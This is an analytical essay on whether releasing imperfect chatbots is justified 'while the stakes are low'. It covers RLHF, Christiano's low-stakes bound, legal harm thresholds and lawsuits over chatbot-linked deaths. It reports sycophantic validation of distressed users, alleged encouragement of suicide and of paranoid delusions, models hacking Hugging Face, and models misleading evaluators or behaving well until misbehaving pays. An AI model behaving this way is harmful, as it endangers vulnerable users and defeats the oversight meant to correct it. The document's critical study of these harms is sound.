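# Learning from weak AI while the stakes are low: catastrophe, individual harm and the chatbot deaths

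## The case for learning from weak AI, and a father's objection to it

AI companies release systems that they know to be imperfect. One defense of this practice is the learning-while-weak argument, which holds that developers should release AI and correct it now, because present failures are tolerable and developers can learn from them how to make later, stronger systems safe. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave a short version of this argument at the TED conference on 11 April 2025. He said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by deploying them to the world and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low", according to The Singju Post's transcript.

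Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT for months, died by suicide that same day. His father, Matthew Raine, quoted Altman's words to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025 and then asked, "low stakes for who?" (Raine 2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*).

### How developers train a chat assistant

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. It is built around a language model, a large neural network trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. It may answer a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web, and it may reproduce the abuse that is also common there.

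Developers correct much of this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model produces two or more answers to the same message, and a person marks which is better. After many thousands of such comparisons, engineers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices. The reward model gives every answer a score, r, and the fitting adjusts the scores so that the predicted chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

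1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to prefer either answer, and a two-point lead for A means that about 88% of people should prefer it. Engineers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because training only for high scores tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

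This procedure doesn't require anyone to write down what a good answer is. The assistant picks up whatever habits earned good marks, and people sometimes give good marks to things that are bad for them. The obvious example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. Someone comparing two replies may reasonably prefer the warm one to the blunt one. But the same warmth can be bad for a person in distress over hundreds of conversations, and a rater who sees one exchange at a time can't notice this.

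Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive AI systems to real users and using what goes wrong to improve the next one. It can also reveal failures that are too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a model goes badly wrong in one conversation in a million. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure even once. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Altman said ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. If each of them had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 500 times a week. The failure rate is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any rare failure.

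### The argument in five premises

Taken apart, the learning-while-weak argument looks like this:

1. Failures now are affordable.
2. Release reveals failures that tests miss.
3. Developers correct the failures that release reveals.
4. The lessons carry over to stronger systems.
5. Waiting would leave a first attempt at high stakes.

Most of the premises concern knowledge: that release produces it, that developers use it, and that they will need it more later, when mistakes will do more harm. These could all be true and the practice still be wrong. Doctors also learn from what happens to patients, but no regulator lets a company sell an untested drug on the ground that the results would be instructive. Only premise 1 concerns the harm done by release, and the dispute begins there. A defender who gives up that premise can still argue that the knowledge is worth the harm, but that is harder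 to show and requires some estimate of both.

### How OpenAI arrived at it

The best early evidence that releasing a model reveals problems that tests miss comes from GPT-3, a text-generating model. OpenAI opened it to outside developers in June 2020 through an API, an interface that let them build their own products on it. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what followed. The company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malware, but it went on to stop hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

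OpenAI capped the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then found that such caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and the staff came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. Published test sets did not help much, because some measured a single narrow bias, some used multiple-choice questions, and some used prompts unlike anything that real users type. OpenAI built its own classifiers for violent, hateful, erotic and self-harm content. It then used them to filter the data on which it trains models, a small example of using lessons from one system to build another.

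This is decent evidence that developers learn things from releasing a model that they do not learn from forecasting. But it is OpenAI's account of its own conduct and gives no incident counts, and OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to act on some misuse for which it had no clear policy. The examples also concern people who misused the model, which is a different problem from people being harmed by ordinary conversation with it.

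The releases of that period were also narrow. GPT-3 began as a private beta, open to a limited group of users. OpenAI reviewed what developers meant to build, limited how much text they could generate and studied new uses with a few customers before allowing them widely. It dropped the waiting list only after gaining confidence in its ability to catch misuse. Failures were tolerable partly because few people were exposed to them. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the general public in November 2022 with no such limit. With 500 million weekly users, its failures can be tolerable only for some other reason.

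In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI connected this practice to its aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that it had to release weaker systems first and adapt as it learned from them, to minimize the number of situations in which it had only "one shot to get it right". The worry is presumably that if a developer keeps its systems in the laboratory until they are very powerful, people will first use them when a mistake could already be beyond repair. OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very difficult to plan in a vacuum.

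OpenAI wrote in this document that a gradual transition would let people collectively work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". It meant social choices about what AI may do, how to deal with bias and what to do about lost jobs. Two years later, on the TED stage, Altman used nearly the same words about finding faults in a product. Applying the idea to products is less safe, because a fault in a chat assistant reaches whoever is using it before anyone has repaired it, whereas a legislature that writes a bad rule on job displacement can amend it the next year.

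OpenAI also said it would "significantly change" its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, but it gave no threshold for doing so. Its examples of harms were help for malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and an unsafe race between developers. They did not include harm to a user from the product.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the fullest theoretical statement of the case. It contrasts two views of progress. On the discontinuous view, AGI arrives in a jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world, and developers can only practise for it by treating each current system with far more caution than its power seems to warrant. On the continuous view, AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.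 OpenAI said it had once held the discontinuous view and now held the continuous one, on which deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

Whether lessons from weak models carry over to stronger ones depends a great deal on whether abilities arrive gradually or in jumps. After a jump, what a company learned from the weaker model may not apply. OpenAI conceded part of this, writing that insights from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future systems. It also said that model risks might one day become unacceptable even relative to the benefits, and that it might then test in controlled settings or release only to trusted users.

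But continuous progress doesn't show that present failures are acceptable, because AI can improve smoothly and already be dangerous to somebody. In that document, OpenAI described risks ranging from those "affecting one person" to the irrecoverable loss of human thriving, and it counted some as already present.

How much caution iterative deployment allows depends partly on how one interprets the release of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator. OpenAI at first withheld the full model and released a smaller version, for fear of deceptive or abusive text. It later described this caution as a product of the view that AGI would arrive suddenly. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and the first-listed contributor to its 2022 account of misuse, disagreed, saying that the gradual release was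 already iterative. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, has since moved closer to Brundage's account, writing that the fear about GPT-2 was misplaced but led the company to discover iterative deployment. If Brundage is right, a developer can hold a model back, widen access in stages and still learn from its release. Developers then have many options besides releasing to everyone or waiting, so the danger of waiting is a weaker justification for any particular launch.

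OpenAI has kept to the principle. On 18 November 2026 Altman told the New York Times's DealBook summit that facing reality is the only way the company knows to make AI safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report.

### Christiano's case for learning by building

The researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in January 2023. He had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, and he has also given "low stakes" a formal definition. At the time of his argument, ChatGPT was two months old, and some people concerned with AI safety thought that RLHF research had done more harm than good. They argued that it hastened dangerous capabilities by making models more useful and profitable. They also argued that it hid problems, because training on human judgments removes behavior that looks bad and leaves behavior that looks fine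 but isn't, so developers may feel safer than they are.

Christiano first argued that it is hard to work productively on the more difficult parts of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, before anyone has put the basic solutions into practice. Researchers can make some reasonable arguments in advance about how RLHF will eventually fail, but they learn more by building the system and studying it. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, for fairly boring reasons. The first project then went surprisingly well. He thought critics who dismissed later proposals as too complicated to work were making a similar mistake, since engineers can get complicated things working in small steps.

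He also answered the specific charges. Without RLHF, he argued, developers would use cruder fixes that hide problems just as well. Researchers can still train models without RLHF to see what it conceals, and they can use it to produce realistic examples of the failures that worry them most, such as a model that misleads its evaluators. He thought that RLHF accounted for a small part of the speed of AI progress and that others would have developed it anyway. Avoiding it, in his view, would have left people underestimating AI for longer and made the change more abrupt when they found out. This is similar to OpenAI's fear of having only one chance to get it right.

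One critic still pressed the charge about speed, replying that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF and had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, with an effect comparable to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano rejected the figure, arguing that people were going to discover what language models could do sooner or later. But he granted that someone could reasonably think that releasing ChatGPT was a really destructive decision.

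A person can consistently hold both views, because building a system and releasing it are different acts. A laboratory can train a model, study how it fails and publish the results without releasing it to hundreds of millions of people. Christiano's argument therefore gives good support for experimenting rather than relying on prediction alone, but little support for release. The case for release also depends on ordinary use showing things that study cannot, and the experience with GPT-3 is better evidence of that than anything in the defense of RLHF. Christiano also warned that a model might behave well until misbehaving benefited it, then do damage too quickly for anyone to detect or repair, which would make correction impossible.

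### Affordable to whom

In an interview with Politico in October 2026, Altman gave his most open defense of the premise that some failures are tolerable. He argued for accepting "bounded risks", which people understand, in exchange for the benefits and liberty that AI brings, and for refusing catastrophic ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). The bad things he had in mind included major hacks and scams. He would not give up broad access to prevent them all, because he expected people to do orders of magnitude more good than bad with the technology. *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026) quotes him from the same interview as saying that the lighter regulation he favors means accepting some bad things "as society figures out the resilience". Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that a handful of "tech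 oligarchs" should not get to make that decision for everybody else.

Altman's position may well be right as a claim about totals, but Raine is asking about individual losses. Even if the good outweighs the bad a thousandfold and no catastrophe ever happens, a family can still lose a child, and the benefits to other users do not compensate that family. Calling a failure tolerable implies that somebody can bear the loss, but the premise does not identify who. OpenAI does not disclaim responsibility for such losses, since Altman's statement of principles extends the duty to minimize harm to "local harms" as well as catastrophic ones.

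Raine went beyond the question and asked OpenAI either to guarantee to families that ChatGPT is safe or to withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. Taken literally, the demand would end iterative deployment, because no developer can guarantee that a model is free of faults that appear only in use. Even someone who thinks the demand is too strong should still answer the question.

Another part of Raine's testimony counts against the premise that release reveals what tests miss. Citing public reporting, he told the senators that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to beat a competing Google product to market. The premise assumes that developers have tested properly and that only the public could have found the remaining faults. If the reporting is right, that can't be assumed of GPT-4o, and OpenAI's testers might have been able to find some of what the company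 learned from users.

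## What "low stakes" can mean

"Low stakes" has at least three meanings, so Altman and Raine could each be right in a different sense without disagreeing about any fact.

Stakes are low in the catastrophic sense if no failure can do large, lasting damage on the scale of a society or of humanity before someone corrects it. They are low in the individual sense if no failure is likely to seriously harm any one person. They are low in the comparative sense if they are lower now than they will be with stronger systems, however high they are now.

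Each of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a companion chatbot occasionally encourages a lonely teenager to self-harm. The next version will be more capable and will hurt fewer people because it recognizes distress better. The stakes are low in the catastrophic sense, since no society is in danger. But they are not low for the teenagers, and they are not lower now than they will be later, because the current version does more harm.

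An assistant might summarize the news for most of a country's voters with a slight slant that nobody notices for ten years. Each reader would have a few mistaken opinions at worst, so the stakes would be low in the individual sense. But the country might lose its ability to hold elections that the losers accept, and might not recover it for generations. If stronger assistants turned out to be easier to audit and therefore less dangerous, the stakes would not be low in the comparative sense either.

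Stakes can be low in the comparative sense and still be very high. Suppose a company releases a model that can help an amateur make a virus that kills a million people, and a year later releases one that could help kill a billion. The stakes are lower at the first release than at the second, but a million people could still die.

The comparative sense is the easiest to defend, and Altman's wording ("relatively low") fits it best. But it gives little support to the premise that present failures are tolerable, because the stakes can be lower now than later and still be high. It better supports the premise about waiting, because if developers are bound to make a certain mistake, they had better make it when it does less damage, even if that damage is still severe.

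OpenAI did have evidence at the time that the stakes were low in the catastrophic sense. Four days after Altman's talk, it published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how it handles the gravest risks. OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. Its evaluations had found that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and hacking, though it expected this to change soon. This is an empirical claim about what weak models can't do, but it has no bearing on whether a conversation could harm the person having it, because a model can cause that harm without being good at biology.

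### Irreversible for whom?

Whether a loss is irreversible depends on who or what is supposed to recover from it. When a chatbot contributes to a death, the company can retrain the model and civilization carries on as before, but the person who died has lost everything and the family can't get back what it had. "Nothing irreversible can happen yet" is therefore a misleading shorthand for low stakes in the catastrophic sense.

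Taken strictly, the shorthand also excludes far too much. Stairs and swimming pools lead to irreversible outcomes every day, and few people conclude that society can't learn to use them safely. A defender of release who wants to set such cases aside has to define irreversibility for a population of some size. The catastrophic sense of "low stakes" therefore depends on a scale, and it doesn't address losses below that scale, even irreversible ones.

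In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put scale and finality on separate axes of a grid. Scope is the size of the group at risk: personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would suffer, either endurable or terminal. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and a fatal car crash is a personal, terminal one. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom classed the thinning of the ozone layer as global and endurable, and called risks that are both global and terminal existential. In a 2013 revision, he renamed intensity "severity", counted any death as "crushing" whether one person dies or many, and added columns for harms that persist over generations.

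Adam Raine's death belongs in the personal, terminal cell, along with the fatal car crash. The slanted news assistant does local damage that may last for generations. The virus is a global risk, and whether humanity could endure it depends on which of the two models we consider. To say that stakes are low in the individual sense is to claim that the personal, terminal cell is very unlikely to contain many cases. In the catastrophic sense, the claim is about the local and global columns. In the comparative sense, it is about where future systems will fall compared with present ones, so it doesn't correspond to any cell.

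A flaw in a mass product is hard to place on Bostrom's grid. Everyone who uses the product is at some risk, so by his definition the flaw's scope may be global. But his intensity axis measures how badly each member of the group would suffer, and here a few people die while almost everyone else is unharmed. His treatment of cars suggests classifying each harmful event separately, since he filed a single crash under personal risks even though cars endanger people in every country. The grid works well for events, but a flaw causes many of them, and someone still has to add up the harm.

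Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a flaw in a chatbot contributes to 2 deaths a week among people who would otherwise have lived, and that the correction time, from the flaw's release until a fix reaches users, is 30 weeks. In that time, 2 × 30 = 60 people die. Each of them loses everything, but together they are only about one in every 140 million people alive, far too few for a demographer to notice.

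The importance of correction time also depends heavily on which reading is used. If the company fixes the flaw in 3 weeks, 6 people die and 54 live. That difference is negligible to anyone concerned only with humanity's survival, but for the users, the speed of the fix is the most important fact about the company's conduct. The premise that failures are tolerable gives the company no reason to hurry.

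### Christiano's definition

Christiano gave "low stakes" a mathematical definition in 2021. He was looking for a good objective to train AI systems on, and wanted to set aside the separate problem of making sure that a system pursues its objective reliably in new situations. So he assumed a setting in which people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. They care only about its average behavior over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it.

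When stakes are low, nobody has to foresee the tricky cases. If circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but it does little harm before developers retrain it on what actually happened. The low-stakes assumption requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, because either would end the retraining.

The formal version starts with an AI system that receives a sequence of T inputs and gives an output for each. Consider the decision at time t. U_t(y) is the expected value of the future if the system gives the output y and an aligned model, one that acts as people intend, makes all the decisions after that. Christiano then defines two quantities:

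- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is an upper limit on how much U_t can differ between one output and another. It bounds the damage from a single bad decision, provided that good decisions follow.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. Developers can train the model on everything up to time t before it has to make the decision at time t + k.

We can then compare the system with an aligned model over the whole sequence by replacing the aligned model's decisions with the system's, one at a time. First the system makes only the first decision and the aligned model makes the rest, then the system makes the first two, and so on until it makes all T. Each replacement adds the loss from exactly one decision, so the total shortfall is the sum of T one-decision losses. In the worst case, each loss is ρ and the total is ρT.

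A system that learns from its errors should do better. For a well-behaved class of training problems, which mathematicians call convex, there are proofs that the shortfall of such a learner grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. Christiano's goal for the low-stakes setting is therefore a total shortfall of order

ρk√T,

where "of order" means up to some constant factor. With four times as many decisions, the total shortfall doubles and the average shortfall per decision halves, so early mistakes matter less and less over a long run. Nobody can prove much of this kind for neural networks, whose training is not convex, but Christiano expected something similar to hold for them.

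The product ρk is the total damage the system can do before its developers retrain it. Christiano called the setting low-stakes because the bound is meaningful only if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

Altman and Raine differ on that last comparison. If the value at stake is the future of humanity, one life is a tiny fraction of it, and ρk may stay small even with a long delay. But a single decision can destroy all of the value at stake if that value is one boy's life, and then the condition fails even with k equal to 1. The formula can be applied to either value but doesn't determine which one to use. Christiano wrote that "we" care little about a few decisions, and "we" presumably means people deciding on behalf of everybody. His definition is therefore close to the catastrophic sense, though he didn't specify the scale.

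Christiano also never offered the low-stakes assumption as a description of the world. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the proposal for a newsletter, wrote that the assumption was not expected to be true in practice. Researchers were meant to solve an easier problem first, in the hope that the solution would help with the hard one. Christiano thought that even a world of low-stakes decisions could deteriorate in many small steps that people don't understand. A company that cites low stakes as a reason to release a product, however, needs the assumption to be true.

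Shah also observed that the low-stakes assumption is about the environment in which an AI system works, whereas most assumptions in this field are about the system itself. The same model can be low-stakes when it suggests names for a cat and high-stakes when someone tells it that they want to die. So a model's weakness isn't enough to show that the stakes are low. That also depends on who is using the model and what for, and the developer of a chatbot open to the general public has little control over either.

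The bound also depends on developers knowing what a good decision is. In his argument for it, Christiano assumes that they can compute the values U_t exactly, though he says they can't in reality. If they instead train on ratings from people who like flattery, retraining teaches the model to flatter more skilfully, and the shortfall can keep growing in proportion to T. One later reader of the proposal judged that existing techniques had more or less solved the low-stakes version of alignment. Sycophancy is evidence against that judgment, because it is a fault in the objective that more retraining on the same ratings won't remove.

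Correction time is also longer than Christiano's k, which covers only the delay between getting data and having a retrained model. A company must first notice that something is wrong, work out why, and decide to act. A family may learn what was in a chat log only after the user has died, so a developer that waits for such reports will take much longer to correct a model than to retrain it.

### What happens at the scale of ChatGPT

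A second illustration applies the formula to a mass product. Here ρ is one life, because a single message could tip someone into suicide that night. If we generously assume that the company can notice a flaw and retrain the model within a day, k is the number of messages the product answers in a day. For ChatGPT in mid-2025 this was more than 2.5 billion, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, which discusses a study by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. The figure is probably higher now, since BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) puts the number of users well above the 700 million who used ChatGPT weekly in July 2025.

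With these values ρk is 2.5 billion lives, over three times the number of people who were using ChatGPT. A year of messages makes T about 900 billion and its square root about 955,000, so the full bound, ρk√T, is about 2.4 quadrillion lives, nearly 300,000 times the world's population. A better proof might lower that number, but no proof can bring the worst case below the damage a model could do before anyone retrains it. Faster retraining wouldn't lower the bound enough either. United Nations University gives the rate as roughly 29,000 messages a second, so even a correction time of one minute would leave k at about 1.7 million.

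The worst-case bound is useless because it treats every message as possibly fatal. Most messages are requests for a recipe or a piece of code, and no answer to them could be fatal. Many harmful conversations also unfold slowly, and a good reply the next evening can sometimes undo a bad one. Christiano defines U_t on the assumption that an aligned model takes over after the bad decision, so the loss from a typical bad reply may be far below one life. Only a few messages come at a moment when nothing afterwards can repair the damage.

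All this makes a claim of low stakes plausible, but the claim has to rest on evidence that fatal failures are rare and do not affect many users at once. It can't rest on the limited power of each decision, as it does in Christiano's setting.

Deaths have to be extremely rare for the stakes to count as low. At 2.5 billion messages a day, two deaths a week would be about one for every 9 billion messages. No laboratory test could establish a rate that low, so the evidence must come from actual use, and somebody has to look for it. A company that doesn't trace what happens to its users after distressing conversations will find very few deaths, whatever the true number.

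Evidence that failures don't coincide is even harder to get. Suppose two flaws each contribute to an average of two deaths a week. The first contributes to about two deaths in a typical week. The second usually contributes to none, but once every 10,000 weeks on average it contributes to 20,000 deaths at once, which most people would call a catastrophe. ChatGPT has been public for about 210 weeks, and there is about a 98% chance that a record of that length would show no sign of the second flaw.

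Doctors mostly make their mistakes separately. Chatbot users talk to the same few models, and an update can reach all of them within days, so failures could happen to many users at once. But for harm caused by conversation, the people most at risk are in different circumstances and reach a crisis at different times, and what harms one of them may not affect another. I expect their deaths to come one by one, though this argument is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

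Having many users reveals rare failures, but it also multiplies k. Another reader of Christiano's proposal wondered whether assuming low stakes might favor training methods that raise the actual stakes. Mass release looks like an example.

### Where lawmakers and OpenAI set the threshold

The catastrophic sense may require specifying a scale, and the scales people have chosen differ by a factor of thousands.

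California's Senate Bill 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, regulates developers of frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident".

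The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. These criteria do not include encouraging someone to commit suicide.

SB 53 has a lower threshold for some events. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and the term includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes a single death or injury. The statute's list of definitions doesn't include loss of control, and a chatbot giving a user the kind of flattering answer its training rewarded doesn't clearly count.

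The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they make them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This rule may therefore cover an executive's statement that the stakes are low, if "low" means that there is no catastrophic risk. If it means that no user is likely to be seriously harmed, the rule doesn't apply, and any remedy for a false statement has to come from other law.

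OpenAI set a much higher bar in its Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains in the same footnote that its other safety work covers many lesser harms, and that it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. That is sensible for a team concerned with pandemics, but under this definition hundreds of people could die without the harm counting as severe.

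The framework tracks a capability only if the risk from it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to the harm and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe by the definition above, not already achievable without advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Any death is irremediable, so a single suicide meets that last criterion but fails the one about severity. In effect, the framework covers harm that is irreversible for thousands of people rather than for one.

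The same revision dropped a category closer to ordinary conversation. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating how persuasive its models are, although recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category. Persuasion isn't the same as sycophancy, and tests of it might not have caught what went wrong with GPT-4o, but it was the area in which OpenAI had been measuring how a model's words can affect a person's mind.

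OpenAI now uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, includes risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. It notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework's higher threshold may not last. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, the company announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

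Two weeks later it was still applying the existing version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. The April 2025 argument that the models were too limited to do severe harm even without safeguards no longer applies to such a model, so its developer has to rely on the safeguards.

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of several outcomes, the first of which is a person's death or serious harm to their health. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the rest: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.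 The word "irreversible" appears only in the outcome about infrastructure.

| Text | Term | People harmed | Economic damage | One incident required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | One death or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property, no figure | One death is enough |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Yes |
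| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No such clause |

The gap between these texts is smaller than it looks, because the EU definition determines what must be reported after something has happened, while the Californian definition of catastrophic risk determines what companies should assess and plan for in advance. The European Commission's *Article 73* normally gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but after a death they must report as soon as they have established the link between their system and the death.

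Even so, that article may not cover a death after a conversation with a general chatbot, because it applies only to high-risk systems, a legal category for sensitive uses such as hiring. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

### Many deaths and no single incident

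The single-incident clause in SB 53 can exclude much everyday harm, because that harm falls on people one at a time. The flaw described earlier contributes to 60 deaths over 30 weeks, which is above the threshold of 50. But if each death follows from a different person's conversations, there are 60 incidents with one death each, and none comes near the threshold. Even a flaw that killed 6,000 people separately would not qualify, though an accident that killed 51 people in an afternoon could.

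A lawyer might answer that the release of the flawed model is the incident and that all 60 deaths arise from it. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", which leaves room for this argument. The lawyer would still have to show that the model was doing one of the three listed things, and being a harmful companion to a person in despair is hard to fit under weapons, crimes or evading control.

The Preparedness Framework has no such clause, so in principle OpenAI could add up separate deaths. But a flaw that caused 2 deaths a week would take about 19 years to cause 2,000, the minimum that could be called "thousands". And the framework's categories (biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself) would not lead anyone to start counting such deaths.

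One reasonable argument for drawing the line this way is that a disaster that happens all at once leaves no time to learn from it, whereas a developer can find and fix a flaw between separate deaths. This is Christiano's reasoning about retraining, and it is why a legislature might want special rules for sudden disasters and leave the rest to product liability and consumer law. But this reasoning holds only if somebody connects the deaths and the developer then acts. Otherwise, the flaw in the example could contribute to 2 deaths a week for decades without ever becoming a catastrophic risk under California's definition.

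## What is documented about deaths and other harms

The figure of two deaths a week in that example is invented, and nobody knows the true number. The evidence is mostly lawsuits, some of which quote chat logs at length. The rest is statistics from OpenAI, reports by psychiatrists and a few experiments.

A chat log is excellent evidence of what a chatbot told someone, but much weaker evidence of how it affected them. Lawyers choose which passages of a log to quote in a complaint, and the rest of the complaint is one side's account until a court has heard the other side. OpenAI's statistics cover hundreds of millions of people but describe what users type, not what happens to them afterwards. A psychiatrist can examine a patient and the log together, though only one patient at a time. Experiments are the best way to isolate a chatbot's effect, but they are practical mainly for outcomes milder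 than death, such as loneliness.

### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had talked at length with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its developer, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google. According to AI Standard of Care, she alleged that the chatbot told her son to "come home" moments before he died. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

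Character.AI argued that its chatbot is software, not a product, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech shields it from such suits. On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed the product liability claim to go ahead. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the ruling as treating Character.AI as a product where the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

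The court ruled before anyone had tested the evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether the law would then offer her a remedy. The ruling helps other families who want to sue, but it is not evidence that the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

The parties then settled, so a jury is unlikely to decide what the chatbot did. The settlement was announced on 7 January 2026, according to swspeech.pages.dev, a site that follows lawsuits over AI speech. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization that represents Garcia, still listed the case as active on 18 February, perhaps because the paperwork was unfinished.

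### Adam Raine

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after his death. They allege that over several months ChatGPT went from helping with homework to being their son's "suicide coach". They claim ChatGPT worked as designed, "to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed" (Courthouse News), which amounts to an allegation of sycophancy. They also argue that OpenAI could have intervened, because it already blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

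In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), its lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also wrote that he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing. He objected in particular to its argument that Adam had broken the terms of use, saying Adam had used ChatGPT the way its makers programmed it to be used.

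Both sides could be right about what the log contains. A hundred referrals are evidence that the safeguards worked many times, but also that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger and the conversations continued. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but they also place him among the users whom a validating reply could harm most.

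The dispute over selective quotation may be easier to resolve. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted portions of the chats that needed more context, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. If the rest becomes public, outsiders will be able to check each side's account against the same text. According to Mondaq, the court had not yet decided in early 2026 whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death.

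### Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

A conversation with a chatbot can also endanger people who take no part in it. In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut.

Both estates have sued. The mother's estate filed first, suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court in December 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). The son's estate filed in federal court on 29 December, according to the docket in Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). Lyons, who administers his estate, alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were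 trying to assassinate him. She argues that OpenAI rushed or ignored its safety procedures before launching GPT-4o, the model he used.

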